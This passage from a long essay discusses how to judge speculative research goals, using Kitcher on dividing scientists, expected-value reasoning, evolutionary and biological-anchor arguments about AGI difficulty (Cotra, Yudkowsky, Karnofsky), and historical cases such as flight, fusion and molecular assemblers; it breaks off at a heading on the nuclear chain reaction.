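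Some projects achieve almost nothing until they have enough people. Kitcher also considers a curve on which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as researchers are added. If the long shot needs 40 researchers to reach its ceiling of 10%, then on this curve a single researcher would have less than a 0.02% chance of success. A funder should then either give the project enough researchers or not fund it.

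Kitcher's best historical case is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous arguments that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few of them, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory anyway, and geologists now accept that continents move. But Kitcher also thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley and a few others kept working on phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, which turned out not to exist. He argues that a minority is useful as insurance, whether or not it turns out to be right.

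Kitcher suggests that ambition could produce a sensible division of researchers without anyone planning it. When many scientists are competing for one prize, a scientist may have a better chance of winning another that fewer people are trying for. That wouldn't happen in the staffing example if the two prizes were equal. With all 100 researchers on the likelier goal, each has about a 0.60% chance of winning, whereas the first to switch would have a 0.49% chance. The long shot's prize would have to be about 3.4 times as large to keep 32 people working on it. Kitcher acknowledges that self-interest produces a sensible division only if the long shot's prospects aren't too poor. So a funder who wants people to work on very speculative goals may have to pay them to do it.

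Later work gives some reason for caution. In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon used simulated scientists to argue for the value of deliberately trying new approaches. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson reply that this strategy need not be the best and that the simulations don't establish a reason to divide the work. Kitcher's result doesn't rest on those simulations, but it depends heavily on the long shot's ceiling. If the ceiling is 1% instead of 10%, the long shot should get only nine people, and at 0.3% it should get none.

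### Large payoffs

Supporters of a speculative goal often argue that its value would justify the work even if the chance of success is small. The usual test is to multiply the value of success by its probability. A goal worth 100 with a 2% chance of success has an expected value of 2. A goal worth 5 with a 50% chance has an expected value of 2.5, so the smaller goal is better if both require the same resources. The larger goal is better if its chance of success is above 2.5%.

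The choice therefore depends on whether the probability is 2% or 3%. For a goal with no instance and no derivation, hardly anyone could claim to tell these apart. An enthusiast who assumes 3% will conclude that the goal is worth pursuing, and a sceptic who assumes 1% will conclude that it isn't, so each conclusion only reflects the probability they assumed.

Larger payoffs make this worse. If the goal is worth a million instead of 100, it beats the smaller goal whenever its chance of success is above one in 400,000. Nobody can show that a vague but conceivable goal has a smaller chance than that, so supporters could justify almost anything by claiming large enough benefits.

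Fischer discusses the same difficulty more generally. He defines a project's worth as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost, and points out that calculating this exactly would require gains and costs in the same unit, a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each. Basic research rarely provides these. Fischer still finds the approach useful for comparisons. If two projects promise the same expected gain, scientists should choose the cheaper one. The calculation can also be run in reverse to show that the goal worth 100 needs a chance of success above 2.5%. Its supporters can then explain why they think its chance is that high.

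Asking experts may not help with distant goals. In 2022 Jamie Shaw argued that, for research without a practical deadline, we can treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, so choosing among them is a matter of taste. Fischer reports that Shaw relies on studies comparing reviewers' scores with what the research later achieved. The scores have some predictive value for up to about five years, but not for longer. Fischer objects that basic research has deadlines too. For example, if particle physicists wait too long to build another collider, young physicists will have no experiment to train on and the field may lose the skills it needs. This is a good reason to decide on time, but it doesn't make the distant results easier to predict.

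Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, also writing in 2022, propose an approach that doesn't require probabilities. They describe features of a question that oblige scientists with the right skills to pursue it, and defects that count against pursuing it. For instance, some biologists are obliged to work on vaccines during a pandemic, and nobody should run an experiment that makes animals suffer needlessly. Either consideration can give way to a stronger one. Fischer points out that most projects have both good features and defects, so somebody still has to weigh them. For a speculative goal with an enormous payoff, they would have to decide how much its poor prospects should count, which is the original problem.

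### What can constrain the probability

A funder can make these guesses less arbitrary by asking for partial results, measurable steps and a stated condition for stopping.

Partial results are most informative when researchers predicted them and got them by the method they intend to keep using. It is often unclear whether results meet both conditions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, disagree about whether their own results do.

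Dividing a goal into measurable steps makes excessive optimism easier to spot. Suppose a goal requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. Someone who claims a 20% chance for the whole goal has to believe that the steps average about 72% each, and outsiders can ask why. Reviewers also seem to have some skill at predicting outcomes less than five years away, which helps if each step is that short.

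A goal with checkable steps can be worth pursuing even if the steps don't make success more likely. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that a theory's testability is a good reason to work on it because tests help scientists find out whether it is true, even though testability is not evidence that it is true.

In the best case, researchers will learn something important whatever happens. Duerr and Fischer describe arguments that a project has this guarantee, known as "no-lose theorems". Physicists had one for the Large Hadron Collider without knowing that the Higgs boson existed, because either finding it or ruling it out would have been very informative. The search for further particles had no such guarantee. Many physicists expected to find some near the Higgs boson's energy, because otherwise the numbers in their theory seemed too finely tuned. After years without a discovery, they have come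 to doubt that argument.

Most speculative goals have no such guarantee either, and for them a condition for stopping can make a large difference. Suppose the goal worth 100, with a 2% chance of success, would cost 3 in all. Its expected gain before costs is 2, so the programme loses 1 on average. Now suppose the first step costs 0.5, has a 10% chance of working, and is necessary for reaching the goal. If the step works, the chance of reaching the goal rises to 20%, so the overall chance is still 2%. A funder who agrees to stop if the step fails will always spend 0.5 but will spend the other 2.5 only one time in ten, so the average cost falls to 0.75. The expected gain before costs is still 2, so the programme now comes out ahead by 1.25 on average.

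This works only if the first step is a real test of the method. Climbing a tree is the kind of step towards the Moon that Dreyfus ridiculed, and succeeding at it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of getting there. If the chance of reaching the goal were still 2% after the first step succeeded, spending another 2.5 would bring an expected gain of only 2, so the funder should stop.

The funder also has to stop when the condition is met. Researchers whose first step has failed often have a plausible reason to try once more, and sometimes they are right. Feyerabend's objection applies here too, since a limit of three years is no more correct than a limit of four. But a funder who always grants another year will eventually pay the full cost of 3 for an expected gain of 2.

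## Whether a natural example says how hard the goal is

People estimating a goal's chance of success would like a natural example to show how hard the goal is, as well as that it is possible. The human brain evolved without a designer, uses about 20 watts and takes a couple of decades to mature. Some researchers think such facts indicate how hard it will be to build AGI. Others accept the brain as proof that AGI is possible but doubt that we can infer the difficulty from it.

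### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that engineers should be able to produce intelligence, as evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects flew before people did, and Moravec thinks the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should likewise give us "great confidence" that we can soon build intelligence ourselves.

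Chalmers gives a version with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

This argument is appealing because natural selection works blindly, so a designer who can plan ahead, borrow ideas and abandon a bad design ought to do better. Unlike his emulation argument, it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain.

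Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the second, engineers could rerun evolution itself on fast enough computers. Both versions assume that producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.

The version about problem difficulty also assumes that whatever evolution managed without great luck is not extremely difficult for engineers. This assumption needs independent support. Evolution also produced *C. elegans*, and after decades of work nobody can simulate everything that worm does. Someone who already trusts engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

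### What every observer is bound to find

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that evolution may have been lucky. In one of their two scenarios, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces intelligent beings. In both scenarios, everyone who asks how intelligence arose lives on a planet where it did.

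This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If a club admitted only lottery winners, its members could be certain that winning is possible, but they couldn't work out the odds by asking one another.

The existence proof still holds despite the objection, because a single instance is enough, however lucky it was. But the objection weakens the step from "evolution did it" to "it can't be very hard". It also exposes a weakness in Moravec's comparison. People could have evolved on a planet without bats, so the fact that several kinds of animal fly is fair evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Human intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because people would find that it had evolved on their planet however hard that was.

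### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

How much the objection weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, namely what we may infer from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider the two leading answers:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen group, such as all intelligent beings.
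- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal.

In their example, if a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

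Under SSA alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you see the room number. That number is certain to be in the first ten if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. So seeing a number in the first ten makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. Under SIA, you begin by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the same room number cancels out that factor, and you end up thinking the two are equally likely.

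Suppose you are undecided whether intelligence evolves on a tenth of planets with life or on one in a million, and the universe is large enough that it evolves in many places even at the lower rate. If you apply SSA to the group of all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't help you choose, because every member of the group would observe that it evolved on their own planet. If you apply SIA, the higher rate becomes 100,000 times as likely as the lower, because it implies 100,000 times as many observers.

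SIA therefore saves the evolutionary argument. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured their one-in-10^1000 scenario by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the scenario is false. SIA doesn't favour the scenario in which intelligence evolves most easily, though, because humans appeared some 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens, which would be unusual if intelligence arose everywhere and quickly.

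It is odd to learn this much about biology without examining any animals. SIA has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the claim that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain of it. People who reject SIA for such reasons have to look at the evolutionary record instead.

### Octopuses and crows

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use separately from us. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

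The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it can't explain cases like the octopus. If evolving a large, flexible brain from a worm's nervous system required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for several lineages to have done it independently.

Shulman and Bostrom identify several points at which the evolution of intelligence could still have depended on luck. The lucky step may have come before the common ancestor of humans and octopuses. That ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Eyes show how an early feature can make later ones easy to evolve. They developed separately in many kinds of animal, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins that those animals' common ancestor already had. The ancestor of humans and octopuses may similarly have had some obscure feature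 without which no large brain could have evolved.

Evolution may also have needed luck late, in getting from the abilities of a crow to those of a person. No other living species has made that step, but this is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to make it might prevent any other from following, even if the step were easy. Humans already occupy the role of dominant tool-user and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, drove all other hominids extinct. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that doesn't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be adapted to do much else.

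In a set of slides, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor, the last step from animals such as crows and chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from the animals alone which is right.

### Counting the lucky steps

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson call a step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps, one after another, and that a planet stays habitable for a time T. The chance of completing all the steps by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. So among the planets that succeed at all, the share that have succeeded by time t is

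(t/T)^n.

Shulman and Bostrom put the Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain, so about 0.8 of it has passed. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of planets that complete all the steps would do so as early as the Earth did. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. Our ancestors therefore probably didn't need to pass dozens of hard steps. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

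The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, counting only the attempts that succeed. In those attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. A single step could therefore have been extremely improbable, and the timing would look about the same. Carter himself argued from the timing that intelligence is probably rare.

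For AI, it matters which step needed the luck. If the unlikely event was the origin of the first cell, engineers can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. They should worry if it was the evolution of some feature of brains that they have to reproduce. The octopuses and crows are evidence against extraordinary luck in much of the evolution of brains, though not at the beginning or the end. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the assumption that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve, and that SSA gives it perhaps moderate support. This seems right, but moderate support is much weaker than the "great confidence" that Moravec wanted.

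### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Other researchers have tried to get a number out of the example. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to rerun evolution on a computer. They started with the 10^19 insects alive today, gave each one the 100,000 or so neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron requires about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore have to perform

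10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37

operations a second. With cruder or more detailed neurons, they put the range at 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16.

Much of that work would be unnecessary. A great deal of selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and into removing harmful mutations that kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think a well-designed version might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but say they have no good way to choose among these figures.

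In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI". She meant a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's summary of her report describes six "biological anchors", each a different guess at the computation needed with the methods of 2020.

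| Anchor | Assumption | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about what one brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The model computes about as fast as a brain and can learn from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model computes about as fast as a brain and has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
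| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes from weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training costs what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This can be measured at once when a model predicts the next word, but it might take years when a model manages a company.

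The lifetime anchor estimates how many operations a brain performs while growing up. It multiplies 10^9 seconds, roughly the age of a 32-year-old, by 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate of the brain's speed, to get about 10^24 operations. This doesn't account for machines often being less efficient than their natural counterparts. Epoch AI gives a starting figure of about 10^27 and says that even this seemed far too low, which is partly why Cotra's median is higher.

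The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous search that eventually found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, no more than a nematode. Spread over a billion years, her total works out to a few thousand operations per second for each animal, or about ten per second for each of a nematode's 302 neurons. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1,000 per neuron, the total would be about 100 times larger.

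The estimates 10^24 and 10^41 are 17 orders of magnitude apart. A computer that needed one second for the smaller job would need about three billion years for the larger. Even from Cotra's adjusted lifetime median of 10^28, the gap is 13 orders. The range is too wide to be very informative, because "what it took to make a brain" has no single meaning. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation it took to evolve the structure that a newborn's brain already has. The evolution anchor includes all of it, along with the computation of animals that contributed nothing to that structure.

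Training runs have passed the bottom of the range. Epoch AI estimates that PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, or two and a half times the simple lifetime product. PaLM did not transform the world. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, or about 500 times the product. So a brain's lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of those years. But Grok 4 was a factor of 20 below Cotra's lifetime median and a factor of 200 trillion below her evolution anchor, so it hardly tests the rest of the range.

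### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that all such estimates are worthless. He accepts the brain as proof that AGI is possible and expects somebody to build it eventually, but he argues that we can't infer what machines will need from what brains use.

Yudkowsky's main argument is a comparison with energy. The brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use power. Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we don't understand the details of either.

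Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, who estimated in 1988 from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and AGI to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Yudkowsky says Moravec extrapolated computing power, the one quantity he could graph, but also needed to know how fast people would learn to design AI and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge.

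Yudkowsky is confident that a machine could match a brain with less computation than the brain uses. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow ones working side by side, but many slow machines often can't imitate a fast one. If he is right, the lifetime figure isn't a minimum, even though PaLM showed that it wasn't enough for the methods of 2022.

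Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky). He claimed that anyone who learned how the first AGI actually uses computation would trust the biological comparison less. Ngo replied that looking into details had sometimes moved him the other way. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would improve abruptly because humans had, by evolutionary standards. After learning more about human evolution, he decided that a sudden cultural change had helped cause the human leap, and that nothing like it would happen when people train AI. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to state his general claim in a way that would answer this.

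### An upper limit instead of an estimate

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that the anchors are most useful as soft upper limits. If one expensive method would work, people will probably have built transformative AI by the time they can afford that method, either with it or with a cheaper one. The limit holds even if the eventual method is nothing like evolution or today's neural networks. He finds it hard to see how the amount of computation evolution used could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

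He also discusses the comparison with energy. He would be interested in an estimate based on watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. This answers the charge that the two comparisons are equally silly well, but the steady improvement is a fact about machines that somebody could have noticed without ever having heard of the brain.

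A commenter replied that evolution and human research explore possible designs so differently that the resources one needed are a poor guide to what the other will need. Karnofsky answered, correctly, that this difference doesn't refute the guess that the cleverer method will need no more. If a stranger to a city finds the station after wandering for three hours, someone with a map can probably find it in less time, even though the two search in quite different ways.

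Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that an upper limit requires a method that would work. He doubted that the language models of the time would reach human-level intelligence however far they were scaled. Evolution did produce intelligence on Earth, but because of the selection effect, this doesn't show that it would usually do so. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, someone rerunning the Earth's history would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^47. Shulman and Bostrom noticed the same problem in their own calculation. Animals also evolved in a physical world that already existed, whereas a programmer would have to simulate one, and neither estimate includes the computation this would take. So 10^41 is an upper limit only if intelligence was not too unlikely to evolve on Earth and a fairly simple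 simulated world would be enough.

### Which number mattered

Cotra's anchors led to even odds of transformative AI by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*. In a later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he finds that, as she assumed, AI improved in a fairly smooth and measurable way, mainly because companies used more computation, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. This supports Cotra's decision to measure progress in computation but leaves open whether she was right about the amount.

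Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of how quickly methods would improve, which had nothing to do with brains. She assumed that better methods would make each operation about 30% more useful every year. According to the figures Alexander cites, the improvement was about 200% a year, or a factor of three. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

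After five years at 30% a year, a task needs a bit more than a quarter of the computation it needed at the start; at 200% a year, it needs 1/243. A training run that would have taken 10^35 operations with the methods of 2020 would take nearly 3 × 10^34 by 2025 at the slower rate and about 4 × 10^32 at the faster one. To this extent, Yudkowsky was right that the computation needed for AGI depends mostly on what people know about building it. His critics were also right that people could measure the change, though they had to measure it in machines.

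## What flight, fusion, gold-making and other old goals show

People who disagree about AI often compare it to older goals. Moravec cited flight as a reason to expect that engineers can match nature, and Dreyfus cited alchemy as a warning that early success can end in failure. The table below sorts seven well-known goals by whether anyone knew of a natural example when work began, and gives the outcome of each.

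| Goal | Natural example known at the start | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds, bats and insects | Reached in 1903 |
| Fusion power | The Sun | No power plant after some seventy years |
| Molecular assemblers | The machinery of living cells | Nobody has built one |
| Nuclear chain reaction | None | Reached in 1942 |
| Turning other metals into gold | None | Reached in the twentieth century, in useless amounts |
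| Perpetual motion | None | Impossible |
| Hilbert's programme in mathematics | None | Impossible as Hilbert conceived it |

### Powered flight

Early inventors mostly tried to fly by flapping, as birds do. A flapping wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward. The English baronet George Cayley realised that a machine could do the two separately, with a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*, he had sketched an aircraft of this kind by 1799.

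Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, which he published in 1809, called the idea of strapping wings to a man's arms "ridiculous enough". He estimated that a bird's breast muscles provide more than two-thirds of its strength, while the muscles a man could use for flapping make up no more than a tenth of his body. But Cayley had also noticed that large birds can glide for some time without flapping. The air pushes on a gliding bird's wing at right angles to its surface, and he split this force into two parts. One part, L, points upwards and supports the weight. The other, D, points backwards and slows the bird. If the wing makes an angle θ with its path, then

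D = L tan θ.

In Cayley's example, a man and his machine together weigh 200 pounds, and the wing meets the air at 6° while moving at 35 feet per second. The tangent of 6° is about 0.105, so a forward push of 21 pounds is enough to keep them in the air. The push can come from any source, whether or not it resembles part of a bird.

Cayley lacked a light engine. At 35 feet per second, one horsepower provides a push of about 16 pounds, which by his formula supports about 150 pounds. He designed an unusually light steam engine of one horsepower, but with coal and water for an hour it would have weighed between 153 and 163 pounds, so by his own figures it could not quite have lifted itself. He went back to flapping designs several times, though his unpowered gliders worked. One carried his coachman about 900 feet in 1853.

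Cayley wrote his paper after reading that Degen, a Viennese watchmaker, had risen into the air on artificial wings, which he took as "sufficient proof" that a man could fly like a bird. But a balloon had supported most of Degen's weight, according to a note in the paper's online edition. The published reports had left this out, so a false existence proof helped to start the serious study of flight.

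Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, began working on human flight in 1899. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* quotes Wilbur's later testimony that people treated it as "the standard of impossibility". The brothers thought it might be possible because thousands of animals with very different bodies could fly. They decided that others had nearly solved the problems of wings and engines, but not balance. They solved this by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and rose.

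Birds were only a limited help to the Wright brothers. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur called the buzzard's flight a convincing demonstration that skill mattered more than motors. But in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he remarked that a bird balances so well that its skill "is not apparent to our sight". In *Orville Wright*, a collection of quotations, Orville compares the bird to a magician whose methods one notices only after learning the trick.

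On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew for 12 seconds and covered 37 metres, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer*. The aeroplane's petrol engine weighed roughly 15 pounds per horsepower, about a tenth as much as Cayley's steam engine would have.

Several well-informed people had thought human flight was a long way off. In 1869 Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* concluded that people would not fly until somebody discovered a material as strong and light as a goose quill. The Wrights built their aeroplane mostly of wood, cloth and wire, which were all available in 1869. Futility Closet's *unquote 405* (2012) quotes US Navy chief engineer George Melville, who wrote in 1901 that a commercial flying machine was no nearer than it had been ages ago.

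The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the most careful case against flight, eight weeks before the Wrights succeeded. Beaty (1999), in *Re: Newcomb's paper*, quotes his remark that "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." Newcomb was right, because a bird proves only that something with the weight of a bird can fly, and size makes flight harder. The newspaper article *The Prospects for Flying* explains his argument that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length, while its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight.

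However, lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster. That requires a powerful engine, and according to an analysis Beaty recalls, Newcomb's main mistake was not foreseeing how light petrol engines would become for their power. Newcomb never claimed that flight was impossible in principle. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in the same article that people in the twentieth century would quite likely discover natural forces that would let them fly between continents.

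### Fusion power

The Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium. Physicists worked out how in the late 1930s, and by the early 1950s governments were paying for research on fusion reactors. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

The Sun is a poor model for a power station. Atomic nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they are very hot and stay packed together for long enough. In the Sun, gravity holds them together, but that takes the mass of a star. Fusion in the Sun is also extremely slow. A proton in the core takes billions of years, on average, to fuse with another. Per kilogram, the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts, several thousand times less than a living person. A piece of the Sun that produced a gigawatt of heat, enough for a fairly small power station, would weigh about five billion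 tonnes.

Engineers therefore use a different fuel and a different way of holding it. Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that react far more readily than ordinary hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees, compared with about 15 million at the centre of the Sun. One method confines the hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Another uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

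Researchers measure progress in fusion by Q, the energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or its target. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target* reports results from the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15, for a Q of about 1.5. In April 2025 they delivered 2.08 megajoules and fusion released 8.6, for a Q of about 4.1. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reported in August 2026 that only one machine in the world had achieved a Q above 1.

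Q ignores the energy that the lasers waste. The California lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so even the shot of April 2025 returned only about 3% of what they used. Suppose that a future plant's lasers turned 10% of their electricity into light, and that its turbines turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity. The plant would need a Q of

1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25

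just to power its own lasers. It would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO, whereas the Californian laboratory had achieved a Q above 1 only ten times by October 2025.

Shankland's employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, hopes its tokamak SPARC will be next. The company's newer superconducting magnets make a smaller machine possible. BrothersJudd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026) reposts a report that SPARC should start operating in 2027. Q leaves out the electricity for the magnets, the cooling and the losses in heating, so the report is wrong to describe a Q above 1 as producing more energy than the machine consumes. POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy* says the company plans to follow SPARC with a power plant in Virginia.

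Other projects are further behind. On 8 October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first", having heated plasma in its machine to about 12 million degrees. That is about an eighth of the temperature SPARC is designed to reach. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) accepts the result but says it doesn't mean a power plant is a few years away.

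The first hydrogen bomb, in 1952, showed that engineers could start large-scale fusion themselves, something the Sun's existence could not establish. But nobody could run a power station on bombs of that kind, and engineers still had to find a way to release the energy gently and cheaply.

### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building molecular assemblers, devices that would make things by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions. He expected them to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Living cells already do something similar. For example, a ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids one at a time in the order that the cell's genetic instructions specify.

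The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes his two objections. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release an atom after moving it. The book points out that these objections apply to building molecules mechanically, not to self-replication.

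Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces a series of letters in which the two men argued about this:

1. Drexler said that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, and that assemblers wouldn't need them either. An assembler would position whole molecules, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours.
2. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work only in water and can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.
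3. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Small conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He calculated that such devices could perform millions of operations a second as reliably as a computer's switches.
4. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Something has to guide many atoms at once, as an enzyme does, and he thought that very few reactions would work without such guidance.

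The ribosome answers the objection about fingers well, because it builds molecules precisely without fingers. It is much weaker support for Drexler's factories, which would work dry, use different materials and have almost no parts in common with a cell. The cell is a natural example of precise molecular construction, but not of a machine that can make almost anything. Drexler's case for such a machine relied on a derivation in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

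Smalley's position also had a weakness, because chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the claim that water is essential. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That may have been true, but nobody had built his version to test it either.

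In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that no one could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular factories of the kind Drexler proposed would be, and it called for experiments. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, though slowly. In 2013 a British team reported a synthetic molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took many hours to add each one, whereas a bacterial ribosome can add more than ten a second. Other researchers now design new proteins by computer, which is closer to the chemistry of cells than to Drexler's factories.

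Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and extend human life. It has not done so yet, which is some evidence against his schedule but little evidence that Smalley was right about what is possible.

### The nuclear chain reaction

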